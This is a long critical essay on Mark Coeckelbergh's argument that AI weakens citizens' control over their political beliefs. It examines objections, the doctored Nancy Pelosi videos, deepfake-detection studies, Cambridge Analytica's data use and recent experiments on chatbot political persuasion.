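# Mark Coeckelbergh on AI and Citizens' Control over Their Political Beliefs

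## The argument: democracy needs citizens who control their own beliefs

Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian professor of philosophy of media and technology at the University of Vienna, argues in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* that AI weakens citizens' control over how they form and change their political beliefs, and that democracy depends on that control. The paper came out on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so by "AI" he means the machine learning behind recommender systems, search engines, ad targeting and deepfakes. Deepfakes are videos, images or sound recordings made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

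In philosophy, *epistemic agency* is the control a person has over forming and revising their own beliefs. *Political agency* is a citizen's capacity to act in a democracy, by voting, deliberating or contesting what others propose. Coeckelbergh examines how political agency depends on epistemic agency, which places the paper in *political epistemology*, the study of how knowledge and belief work in politics.

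How much citizens have to do depends on the conception of democracy. On thin conceptions, they only need to vote for representatives every four or five years. On thick conceptions, they take part directly, either in reasoned deliberation, as Jürgen Habermas described, or in what Chantal Mouffe calls agonistic struggle, an open political contest between opponents. Some proposals fit neither label well, such as political theorist Hélène Landemore's proposal to have a large body of randomly selected citizens serve as representatives. Coeckelbergh uses the labels as a rough classification and wants his argument to hold for both kinds of democracy.

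### The premises

He does not number his steps, but the argument comes out like this:

1. A citizen can exercise political agency in a democracy only with some epistemic agency.
2. AI, as people now use it, diminishes citizens' epistemic agency by several identifiable routes.
3. So AI endangers democracy.

Most of the support for the first premise comes from one short example. Coeckelbergh writes that a person brainwashed by an authoritarian regime has no control over their political beliefs and therefore no political agency, whether they are voting or joining a debate. Such a person might mark the ballot with nobody standing over them, yet the choice would still be the regime's. On his account, only authoritarian and totalitarian states can do without epistemic agency in their people, because all they want from them is support.

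The example also illustrates Coeckelbergh's distinction between *what* citizens know and *how* they come to know it. Most complaints about fake news concern the first, that voters believe false things and vote badly as a result. Coeckelbergh is interested in damage to how citizens form their beliefs, which can occur even when those beliefs are true. A regime could brainwash people into believing things that happen to be true, and they would still not be making up their own minds.

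Coeckelbergh's argument is easier to make for thick democracy, because deliberation is pointless if nobody can step back from a belief, hear an objection and sometimes change their mind. Thin democracy requires more argument, since voters need not discuss anything, but a vote is still supposed to express something that belongs to the voter. In a talk at the University of Oxford in March 2023, he asked, in effect, what voting would be for if people did not form their own beliefs, since one could instead collect data on the beliefs they hold. Replacing votes with such data is no longer a fanciful idea, and Feofanov (2026), in *The Synthetic Public*, objects to simulated voters on similar grounds.

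Coeckelbergh describes four routes for the second premise. Fake news and deepfakes lead people to distrust what they see and eventually their own ability to judge it; his example is a doctored video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi. Microtargeting, or sending people different political messages based on data about them, allows a campaign such as the one Cambridge Analytica worked on in 2016 to influence voters' beliefs without their noticing. Recommender and search algorithms can help to enclose people in epistemic bubbles, social settings in which other relevant voices are missing, so that they seldom meet a reason to change their minds. The fourth route is the statistical default, his claim that AI makes correlations the usual form of political knowledge at the expense of causal explanation. He told the Oxford audience that he was less confident about this route than about the others.

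The argument's two premises are that citizens need *some* control over their beliefs and that AI leaves them with *less*. This leaves a gap, because citizens could have less control and still have enough. To close it, Coeckelbergh needs either evidence that AI pushes many citizens below the minimum, or a stronger first premise on which political agency shrinks whenever epistemic agency does. Brainwashing is a case of total loss, so it supports neither. He mostly describes a much milder influence, which he compares to nudging, as when a supermarket puts snacks by the checkout to make them easier to choose but leaves shoppers free to walk past. Similarly, AI makes a belief harder to drop without forcing anyone to keep it. Whether that amounts to a loss of *political* agency, and how large a loss, is a matter of degree, so the brainwashing example doesn't settle it. The word "endangers" makes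 his conclusion easier to defend, since a trend can be dangerous before anyone has fallen below the minimum.

He also hedges the second premise. In the abstract, he writes that the paper "shows" that bubbles and the statistical default endanger citizens' epistemic agency, but in the body he qualifies the same claims with an "if" or an "in so far as". He grants that deepfakes had so far had limited political impact. On bubbles, he cites Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank, who argued that people interested in politics can draw on a wide variety of media, which softens the effect of echo chambers (settings whose members have come to distrust outside voices). He also mentions other researchers who observed people becoming less polarised. He says his claims could be read as empirical hypotheses, but his emphasis is on conceptual argument. He therefore argues only that, to the extent that AI has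 these effects, they harm democracy, and for a reason that goes beyond the spread of falsehoods. Whether AI has them is an empirical question. He also sets aside the possible benefits of AI for democracy as a separate topic, so he doesn't judge whether its overall effect is good or bad.

### Whether anyone controls their beliefs

*Doxastic voluntarism*, the view that people have voluntary control over their beliefs, has many opponents. People cannot believe something at will in the way they can raise an arm. Someone offered a thousand dollars to believe, right now, that Paris is in Spain could say the words but could not form the belief. Hilary Kornblith and Kieran Setiya question the notion of epistemic agency itself; Coeckelbergh cites both without going into their arguments. If the critics are right, the first premise is doubtful, because AI cannot take away control that people never had.

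He answered in a later paper, *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025), in the journal *Social Epistemology*. He does not try to settle the old debate over whether people have full voluntary control of their beliefs. Either way, he writes, they can detach themselves from their beliefs to some extent and reflect on them, and they want to: "we wish to be epistemic agents". On this position, which he calls "medium voluntarist", what a person believes, and how far they can change it, depends partly on what they want and partly on their social and technological surroundings. He doesn't expect people to question everything. Some beliefs are so much a part of who someone is that holding on to them can also be an exercise of agency, and the moment when a man is showing his partner that he loves her is a poor time for him to examine whether he does.

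The appeal to what people wish is weak, since people can want control they don't have. The rest of the reply is stronger, because the argument doesn't require that people can believe things at will. They have indirect control over their beliefs because they can choose what to read, look for the other side's case, ask someone who would know, or stop acting on a belief they have come to distrust. Feeds, search results and targeted ads affect these steps. A philosopher who rejects epistemic agency altogether still has to explain what is wrong with the brainwashed voter. Perhaps the problem is that her beliefs no longer respond to evidence. In that case, "beliefs that respond to evidence" can replace "control" in the first premise, and the rest of the argument stays much the same.

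Hanna Gunn and Michael Lynch's chapter *The Internet and Epistemic Agency* (2021) is the nearest source for Coeckelbergh's argument, and in 2022 he named it as an exception to the general neglect of epistemic agency in writing on digital technology. The chapter puts less emphasis on control than he does, defining epistemic agency as the capacity to take *responsibility* for one's own beliefs and similar states of mind, and for what one adds to the wider epistemic environment. Coeckelbergh would probably not accept that this definition avoids the voluntarism debate. People often answer for things they did not choose, but he doubts that anyone can be responsible for beliefs they did not voluntarily form.

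Gunn and Lynch also reach a more mixed verdict on the technology. In Coeckelbergh's summary, they argue that personalised results and the difficulty of judging whose testimony to trust online make it harder to exercise agency responsibly. The internet makes it easy to sort people into an in-group and an out-group, and it encourages what they call epistemic arrogance, a failure to respect what others might know. Yet the same uses of the internet can increase agency in other ways, most obviously by making more information available. Coeckelbergh adopts their points about the losses but does not weigh them against the gains, which is a real weakness in the second premise. A conceptual argument cannot establish whether a citizen who loses some control to a news feed and regains some through a search engine has more or less control overall.

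### Voters who need know little

Another objection grants that people control their beliefs but denies that democracy needs them to. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that democracy is simply a method for choosing leaders, in which elites compete and citizens select which of them will govern. On this minimalist view, asking more of voters is unrealistic and, given how little they know, undesirable. Ill-informed voters are then normal in a democracy, so AI can hardly ruin it by making them somewhat more ill-informed.

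The 2022 paper already gives part of the reply by distinguishing ignorance from a lack of control over one's beliefs. A voter who has read no manifestos and dislikes the governing party because her rent went up is ignorant of a great deal, but she has made up her own mind. Coeckelbergh's first premise requires no more than that on a thin conception of control.

The argument would not have moved Schumpeter much, since he thought politicians largely manufacture the popular will and still called the result democracy as long as the competition for votes stayed open. On such a strict minimalist view, the first premise requires only that voters have enough control over their beliefs that no single competitor can fix the outcome in advance. This is still a reason to worry about large-scale manipulation, but much less of a reason to worry about a citizen who never revises her opinions, because a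 minimalist doesn't need her to. Coeckelbergh seems to have moved some way towards accepting this. In 2022 he wrote that all varieties of democracy assume citizens' control over their political beliefs. In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (2025), a paper on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, he writes that the problems arise "especially" on theories that go beyond minimalist ones, although he repeats that even mere voting fails without epistemic agency.

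### Leaning on other people, and on machines

Nobody checks most of what they believe. People learn their date of birth from their parents and trust engineers about bridges. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that such trust is often rational, for scientists as much as for lay people, because a modern research paper may draw on more expertise than any single author has. If well-informed people constantly rely on others, relying on AI need not be a loss.

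Coeckelbergh accepts the starting point and says that a person's beliefs are part of a wider knowledge community. But he doesn't address the hard part. In his 2025 paper on epistemic agency, he only mentions reliance on expertise as a theme that deserves its own treatment. He also remarks that in a bubble an algorithm does the selecting, not the citizen, but this doesn't answer the problem because newspaper readers don't select the stories either. A more promising answer would distinguish kinds of dependence by whether a person can inspect and withdraw them. A patient who doubts a doctor can get a second opinion, but someone who has no idea that a feed has left anything out has no reason to look for it.

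*Human-AI Political Symbiosis* (Furlanis and Cerovac, 2025) is one of the few papers to discuss Coeckelbergh's argument by name. Furlanis and Cerovac accept his diagnosis that nobody directly stops citizens from forming their own beliefs, but the surrounding technology makes it harder. Yet they recommend more AI, on the grounds that education and regulation have not kept up. The word symbiosis comes from the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people and computers coupled so tightly that the partnership would think as no human brain had. For Furlanis and Cerovac, symbiosis requires the human and the machine to improve each other's abilities while working towards a shared goal. It is *weak* if the two could manage apart but join up for a particular democratic purpose, and *strong* if neither could continue as part of democratic life without the other. They regard nearly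 everything that exists today as weak, and think democracies should prepare for the strong kind.

Their case relies on people and AI having different abilities. A good deepfake fools people because they judge it by how it looks and sounds. A detection system analyzes patterns in the data, so in principle realism alone should not prevent it from identifying a fake. The human partner would supervise the system, compensate for its weaknesses and lead the decision-making. They also mention AI that questions users about their reasoning, which would support epistemic agency if it worked.

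The evidence for all this is thin so far. The tools they describe in most detail, Nightshade and Glaze, alter digital pictures so that image generators cannot learn an artist's style from them, which has little to do with how anyone forms a political belief. Some of the evidence they cite counts against their claims. In a 2023 experiment comparing ChatGPT with Google Search, 70.8% of the participants who had ChatGPT relied on its answers, often without looking further. They also warn about "parasitic" AI, which would grow at the expense of people's political agency, and they think the danger for now comes from the companies that own the systems. Coeckelbergh has a similar fear, that citizens who need a machine to tell them what is fake will end up ruled by those who run it.

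So the objection from dependence challenges the second premise but does not defeat the first. Showing that citizens now rely on AI for their political knowledge is not enough to show that they have lost control of their beliefs. A defender of the second premise must also say which kinds of reliance undermine that control. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full-length reply to the 2022 paper that challenges Coeckelbergh on this or any other point. Grabina (2023) summarizes the paper approvingly for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, under the same title, *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, and raises no objections.

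### The 2024 book and the paper on language models

Coeckelbergh widens the argument in *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024), where he argues that AI, as companies and governments now develop and use it, also undermines freedom and equality. One of the book's eight chapters covers the erosion of knowledge and trust, and much of the rest is about remedies. He wants "democratic AI", shaped by public values from the design stage onwards, along with new political institutions and a renewal of education. He also drops the neutrality of the 2022 paper and argues for thick democracy, in which citizens build a common world by taking part in it and talking to one another. This makes the first premise easier to defend, since deliberation requires people who can change their minds, but it gives readers who prefer thin democracy less reason to agree with him.

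In the paper on language models, Coeckelbergh applies the argument to chatbots and lists five risks. First, chatbots produce falsehoods, by accident or because someone wants them to. Second, a flood of such material can leave people unable to tell true from false. Third, bubbles can persuade each group that it has its own truth. Fourth, people may stop caring about truth at all. Here Coeckelbergh draws on Michael Hicks and colleagues, who argue that ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, built to produce text that sounds right whether or not it is true. The fifth and most original risk is that language models learn from old texts and increasingly from one another's output, so even accurate answers may reflect the past, while democratic politics has to take account of what citizens think now.

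Epistemic agency is only one item in this list. In 2022 Coeckelbergh said his question was not about truth and democracy as such, but the 2025 paper is organised around truth. The newer paper does add to the four earlier ways AI can weaken epistemic agency. Developers build chatbots to produce convincing text, and a fluent, confident answer doesn't prompt the user to check it or think again. This fifth effect can occur without any campaign intending it, and even when other voices are present.

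Reviews of the book have been mostly favorable. Asha Pieper (2024), in a *Horizon Insights* book review, praised its vision but found it abstract, lacking the detailed case studies, data or policy analysis that would tie its claims to particular institutions. The same is true of the 2022 paper, which discusses the Pelosi video and Cambridge Analytica for only about a paragraph each. Justin Ahn, in *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants “Democratic AI” to Build a Common World*, saw unresolved tensions. He found it unclear how citizens, who are supposed to define the common good, should work with the experts who implement it, and how to balance individual liberty with a cohesive community. Ahn also noted that Coeckelbergh raises economic alternatives, such as public ownership of digital infrastructure, without endorsing any of them.

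In *Respuesta a las reseñas de Mark Coeckelbergh*, a reply to reviewers of an earlier book, Coeckelbergh (2024) agreed that manipulation needs deeper empirical study. He added that it also needs conceptual work, because it is still unclear where acceptable political influence ends and manipulation begins.

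## A doctored video of Nancy Pelosi and trust in one's own judgement

Coeckelbergh's main example of a political deepfake conflates two videos of Nancy Pelosi from May 2019, when she was Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and neither was a deepfake. He describes a single video that showed her stammering drunkenly through a news conference, spread on Facebook, and drew millions of views after Donald Trump, then president, posted it on Twitter.

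The clip in which Pelosi sounds drunk came from a talk she gave on 22 May at a conference of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Journalists at the Associated Press (2019) compared it with footage from the broadcaster C-SPAN and concluded that somebody had slowed it down. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told them that whoever made it had not used the latest technology and that "anybody can do this." The journalists reported that the clip had been slowed by 75 percent, but according to The Independent's *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*, analysts found that it ran at about 75 percent of its original speed. The second figure is far more likely, since speech at a quarter of normal speed would be obviously altered. Whoever made the clip also seems to have adjusted the pitch to keep her voice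 from deepening.

Trump posted a different clip. Pulse's *Distorted videos of Nancy Pelosi spread on Facebook and twitter*, a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes it as a Fox Business edit that took about 30 seconds from a 21-minute news conference and strung together moments when Pelosi stumbled over her words. Fox Business said it had not slowed her speech. Trump's personal lawyer, Rudy Giuliani, shared the slowed clip on Twitter, then deleted it after someone texted him to question it. He asked, "How could I have figured out that it was inaccurate?"

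Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* for manipulation like this, which needs no machine learning. If ordinary editing was enough to make people wonder whether the Speaker was drunk, the case can't show that AI endangers democracy. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that people could manipulate images before AI, but he claims that AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce and hard to recognise. He therefore needs evidence that AI makes a difference.

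Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a social media post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission: an authentic video, the same video with a misleading caption, a cheap fake made with simple editing, or a deepfake in which she stated the false claim outright. People found both the cheap fake and the deepfake low in credibility, yet both left them with a false belief. Simple editing was therefore enough to mislead people about the facts, but only the AI-made deepfake also damaged their view of von der Leyen.

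PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with an actual deepfake of Pelosi, in which fake audio made her seem to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. The video hurt her reputation even among viewers who realised it was fake. Coeckelbergh concentrates on people who can't tell what is real, but these viewers arguably show a clearer loss of control over their attitudes than people who are fooled.

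### From distrust to shame

Coeckelbergh argues that fakes can lead, step by step, to the loss of democracy. In his account, fakes become too good to spot, so citizens stop trusting what others show them and then stop trusting their own eyes. They feel ashamed that machines are better than they are at both deceiving and detecting deception. They leave the judging to AI and the experts who run it, and whoever controls the AI then controls what counts as true. He adds that the mere risk of a fake is enough to start this process, because viewers never know whether someone used AI.

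The first step is well supported. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 US adults 18 short silent videos each in November 2025. Half the videos were genuine and half were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and all showed everyday scenes, such as someone preparing food. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim found a similar average of 60% among 87 participants, who recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image but only 43% of those it had made from a text prompt.

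Political deepfakes may be no easier to detect. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), only 16.4% of participants correctly identified a deepfake after watching it, and 58.7% felt sure that synthetic videos were real. Participants who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who said they were not at all familiar.

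The evidence on self-trust is more mixed. An older experiment, *After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2024), comes closest to testing Coeckelbergh's claim. The researchers gave 951 Germans a real or fake news item as audio, video or 360-degree video, and questioned them before and after revealing which it was. People who learned that they had seen a fake then found media in general less credible, while those who had seen the authentic item did not. But the reveal affected both groups' confidence in their ability to tell real from fake. That fits Coeckelbergh's idea that people can come to doubt their own judgement without being deceived. The experiment doesn't show how long this doubt lasts after people leave the study.

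Xue and colleagues found little sign of a general collapse in confidence. Before the task, their participants expected to get 61.9% right on average, which was almost exactly their actual score, and they overestimated their rank among other people by an average of nearly 13 percentile points. Expectations were less accurate within the weakest and strongest quarters. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, and placed themselves around the 59th percentile when they were really around the 13th. The strongest quarter got 82% right after expecting only 64%.

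So the worst judges were overconfident, while the best doubted themselves too much. Coeckelbergh's worry fits the best judges. For everyone else, overconfidence looks like the bigger danger. Xue and colleagues also found that people who were too certain of their answers were more willing to share the videos, though this is a correlation. The participants also knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be while scrolling.

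"Epistemic shame" is the most speculative part of the chain. Coeckelbergh adapts it from the philosopher Günther Anders, who described a "Promethean shame" that people feel when they compare their imperfect bodies with well-made machines. Coeckelbergh says a human liar has much the same abilities as the person he lies to, who could in principle catch him, but he thinks this equality disappears when AI is used to deceive people.

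People can doubt their own judgement without feeling ashamed, however. A shopkeeper who can't spot a forged banknote may be annoyed or may buy a scanner, but she is unlikely to feel humiliated by the machine that printed it. People have also sometimes been better than machines at detecting fakes. *FakeParts* (2025) reports an experiment in which 80 people labelled 20 clips each and averaged 75.3%, higher than every automated method the researchers tried. Detection software changes quickly, so that ranking may be out of date, but it is a reason not to treat it as settled that humans are worse. Coeckelbergh calls the shame partly misleading, because there are always other people behind the AI who have an interest in deceiving. Once citizens see that, anger seems a more fitting response, and he hopes they will try to take the power back.

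### Did anyone ever just believe their eyes?

The step from distrusting others to distrusting one's own eyes assumes that watching a video is a way of seeing events for oneself. The philosopher Regina Rini has defended this assumption, arguing that video has let people check what others tell them without relying on anyone's word, and that deepfakes take this check away.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that recordings never worked this way. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even if she can't name them. Similarly, viewers rely on photographers, editors and broadcasters to follow rules against deceptive manipulation and to punish those who break them. Deepfakes break these rules and so make video less reliable, but people were already breaking them by cutting footage misleadingly, changing its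 speed or presenting it out of context. Habgood-Coote therefore expects the reliability of video to decline but not to collapse suddenly.

He also shows that the problem is old. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert faked photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real communards, and labelled the images with dates and names. American newspapers routinely touched up their photographs in the 1880s. Trust grew later, as journalists built a professional identity around reporting facts and "faker" became an insult.

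This is a serious problem for Coeckelbergh's chain. Giuliani's eyesight was fine when he watched the slowed clip, but he misjudged the people who had handled the footage before it reached him. He also admitted that it matched what he already thought of Pelosi. Doubting a video mostly means doubting other people, which doesn't automatically lead to doubting oneself. Coeckelbergh could reply that knowing whom to trust is also an ability, and that someone who keeps getting it wrong may lose faith in it. The German experiment gives that reply some support.

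Part of Habgood-Coote's case is outdated. Writing in early 2023, he called most deepfakes "superbly janky" and stressed that making a good one took a large set of images, technical knowledge and a lot of computing power. Xue and colleagues made their clips largely by typing descriptions into commercial tools. His remedy also depends on someone being able to punish fakers, and people who post anonymously have much less to lose than a newspaper photographer who could be fired. Coeckelbergh is right that social media lack many of the editorial barriers that newspapers and television had.

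### Trusting video less

Suppose a voter notices that convincing fakes are everywhere and starts to give video less weight. She has changed her mind in response to evidence, as an epistemic agent should. Coeckelbergh counts this as a loss of agency because she has less control over how she forms her knowledge. It seems more accurate to say that she still controls her beliefs but can settle fewer questions by watching video.

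*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* helps to separate knowledge from control over one's beliefs, which is the subject of Coeckelbergh's argument. In a well-known philosophical example, a driver passes through countryside full of barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. She correctly believes that it is a barn, but only by luck, so many philosophers deny that she knows it. Deepfakes create a similar risk for someone who believes a genuine video. That person may lose knowledge without losing any control over what they believe.

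Distrust becomes a loss of agency when it stops responding to evidence. A voter who dismisses every recording, or only the ones that embarrass her own party, can no longer learn from a true one. Suspicion already leads people to misjudge real footage, and participants in Xue and colleagues' experiment mistook more than a third of the genuine videos for AI. Politicians can exploit this by dismissing real footage as fake, and the benefit they gain is known as the liar's dividend. It is uncertain how well this works. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found only one earlier series of studies that had tested whether such lies help the politicians who tell them, and the results differed between written and audiovisual evidence.

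### Elections and the ads of 2026

Cavedon-Taylor (2025) argues in *Deepfakes and Democracy* that there is no evidence deepfakes have swung an election, though they might be expected to have done so by now if they are so hard to detect. Deepfakes have plainly harmed women whose faces people put into pornography, but attempts to use them in campaigns have done little by comparison. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated fake pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government's chief medical adviser during the pandemic. Half a year later DeSantis dropped out and endorsed Trump. An analysis of similar attempts in ten other countries that year also found little effect on election results.

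Cavedon-Taylor attributes this to voters' distrust rather than to poor technology, since criminals had used a cloned voice to steal $243,000 from a company as early as 2019. In this account, politics is already so full of spin and lies that voters believe little of what they come across. They dismiss suspicious clips, so forgers have little reason to make them. The catch-22 is that if reformers made politics more honest, voters would become more trusting, and deepfakes could then do real damage. *Deepfakes and Democracy* presents this as a possibility to prepare for, not a prediction, and the link between more honest politics and more trusting voters remains untested.

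Political deepfakes have already appeared in the campaign for the US midterms of November 2026, which makes it hard to maintain that nobody will bother to make them. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes one from a group called Citizens for Sanity and another that the official Senate Republicans account posted days later. In the second, an AI-made version of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, read old tweets aloud. By April, 31 states had laws on deepfakes in political communications, most with exceptions for material whose origin is disclosed.

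We can infer from the videos what their makers hoped for, but not what viewers believed. The Utah Valley University study behind KSL's headline suggests that a deepfake can influence opinion about as much as real footage, but it doesn't estimate how many votes were changed. A month after the election, nobody seems to have published such an estimate for these ads.

Coeckelbergh can accept the lack of electoral damage, because he is concerned more with how people form beliefs than with who wins. If voters resist deepfakes only because they have stopped believing most political information, he would count that as harm. On Cavedon-Taylor's account, though, politicians and their supporters did most of the harm before AI arrived.

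### Who does the checking

The last step is a slide into technocracy, or rule by experts. Coeckelbergh argues that the people who run the detection machines can claim to be a new version of Plato's philosopher-kings, entitled to rule by their knowledge. He also draws on Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian movements sustain a fictitious world through consistent lying.

Citizens can get help checking a video without giving up their own judgement. The journalists who exposed the slowed clip put it next to C-SPAN's recording, and anyone who doubted them could have done the same. An AI system that pointed users to the original footage would let them make a similar comparison. Users would have to put much more trust in a system that returned only the word "fake", especially if every available checker relied on the same model. Habgood-Coote adds that enthusiasm for detection software distracts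 from other remedies, such as reforming the media, so dependence on machines is partly a choice.

People may still defer to AI too readily, as Furlanis and Cerovac's evidence on ChatGPT users suggested. Knowing more about AI does not reliably protect them. In Xue and colleagues' study, people who rated their own AI literacy highly detected fakes better, but they also overrated themselves by more than others did. Xue and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, which also linked self-reported AI literacy with overestimating one's own performance. People who overestimate themselves may not notice when a machine's answer needs checking.

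Even heavy deference wouldn't amount to technocracy by itself. A court may rely on a handwriting expert to say whether a signature is forged, but the jury still decides the case. Someone who knows which videos are fake doesn't necessarily know how high taxes should be, so Plato's step from knowledge to the right to rule needs a further argument. The regimes Arendt described could impose their fictions because they also had police and censors. AI could help such a government, and Coeckelbergh mentions accusations that China used search algorithms to push state media to the top of results about Xinjiang. This is evidence of what an authoritarian state can do with AI, but not that a democracy becomes authoritarian when its citizens use AI to check claims.

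His concern about ownership is better founded, and the Pelosi case illustrates it even though the video was not made with AI. YouTube removed the slowed clip. Facebook left it up after a fact-checker had rated it false, but said it was trying to limit its spread. Twitter let people keep sharing it and declined to comment. The companies made different decisions about what voters could easily see, and voters had no say in any of them.

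## Targeted persuasion, from Cambridge Analytica to chatbots

Coeckelbergh cites the work of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica as an example of manipulation without fakes. He writes that in 2016 Donald Trump's presidential campaign used data from Facebook users to target voters by personality type. AI sorted the voters into categories and automatically tested thousands of variations of an ad before the campaign chose which one to place. Coeckelbergh counts this as manipulating people's political opinions, even though the ads did not need to contain falsehoods.

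Coeckelbergh relied on press coverage from April 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal was a few weeks old. Investigators have since examined the company's servers and emails, and their findings support some parts of the story much better than others. It helps to ask separately whether the company misused data, whether AI was central to its work, and whether it changed any votes.

### What the investigators found

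Cambridge Analytica did misuse data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) set out its conclusions in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 2 October 2020. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. Some 300,000 people used the app, but it also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated that it had reached the data of up to 87 million people in total. Kogan's company used their "likes" to predict their personality traits, and in June 2014 it agreed to sell the results to SCL Elections, the firm behind the Cambridge Analytica brand. The two companies then matched the profiles to existing voter records by name, date of birth and location, eventually covering about 30 million registered US voters.

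Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty in Britain, and US regulators approved a $5 billion fine, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*. Alexander Nix, a director of SCL Elections, received a seven-year ban from running companies.

Cambridge Analytica's AI was less impressive than its reputation. Its analysts used machine learning to score and group voters, much as Coeckelbergh describes, but they mostly downloaded free, widely used software and tried different models to see which predicted best. The ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. It thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build the models, and it found that some staff had doubts too. The company advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO considered a likely exaggeration.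 A 2015 list of the company's data included personality inventories on 30 million people, with ten data points per person.

The ICO's account covers the testing of predictive models but not of ads, so it doesn't confirm Coeckelbergh's detail about thousands of ad variations. Ad testing doesn't depend on personality profiles anyway, since a campaign can run many versions of an ad and keep whichever gets the most clicks, without any theory of why it works.

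It is unknown whether any of this changed votes. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine which data, if any, was used in a particular part of a campaign. It didn't try to measure the effect on voters. It did conclude that Kogan's data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because the data he passed to the company concerned US voters. Byline Times (2020) complained that pro-Brexit figures were presenting this as a general acquittal, when the ICO's letter was limited in scope and mainly answered a committee's questions. Even so, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues), a 2024 review, repeats the Brexit story as fact.

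The case therefore gives Coeckelbergh a clear example of an attempt to influence voters with data that many of them never knowingly handed over, but not an example of success. If an ad doesn't change a voter's opinions, she has lost some privacy but no control over her beliefs.

Later experiments also cast doubt on the method. Summerfield and colleagues found three studies that had measured how targeted AI-written messages affected people's attitudes, and targeting made no significant difference in any of them. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), customised messages were again not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In one of the experiments in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, however, participants rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and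 were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds, particularly when it agrees with what they already think.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The evidence that conversational AI can change political opinions is much stronger. Two large studies appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

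In the *Science* study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tens of thousands of UK adults held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models on 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the average shift was 9.4 percentage points. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

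Personalisation, supposedly Cambridge Analytica's secret, made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models people's stated reasons for their views, and also trained models on details such as age, gender, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, but training and instructions could matter more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade a person most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

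The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Some techniques borrowed from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than no technique at all. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the instruction to use facts made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive options would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

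The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that the trouble starts when a bot runs out of accurate evidence and "has to start grasping at straws".

Hause Lin and colleagues' *Nature* study tested whether chatbots could also change people's minds about candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the model's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained a month later. The effect was largest among people who had opposed the candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points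 towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Similar experiments followed around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, perhaps because few voters had firm opinions about it.

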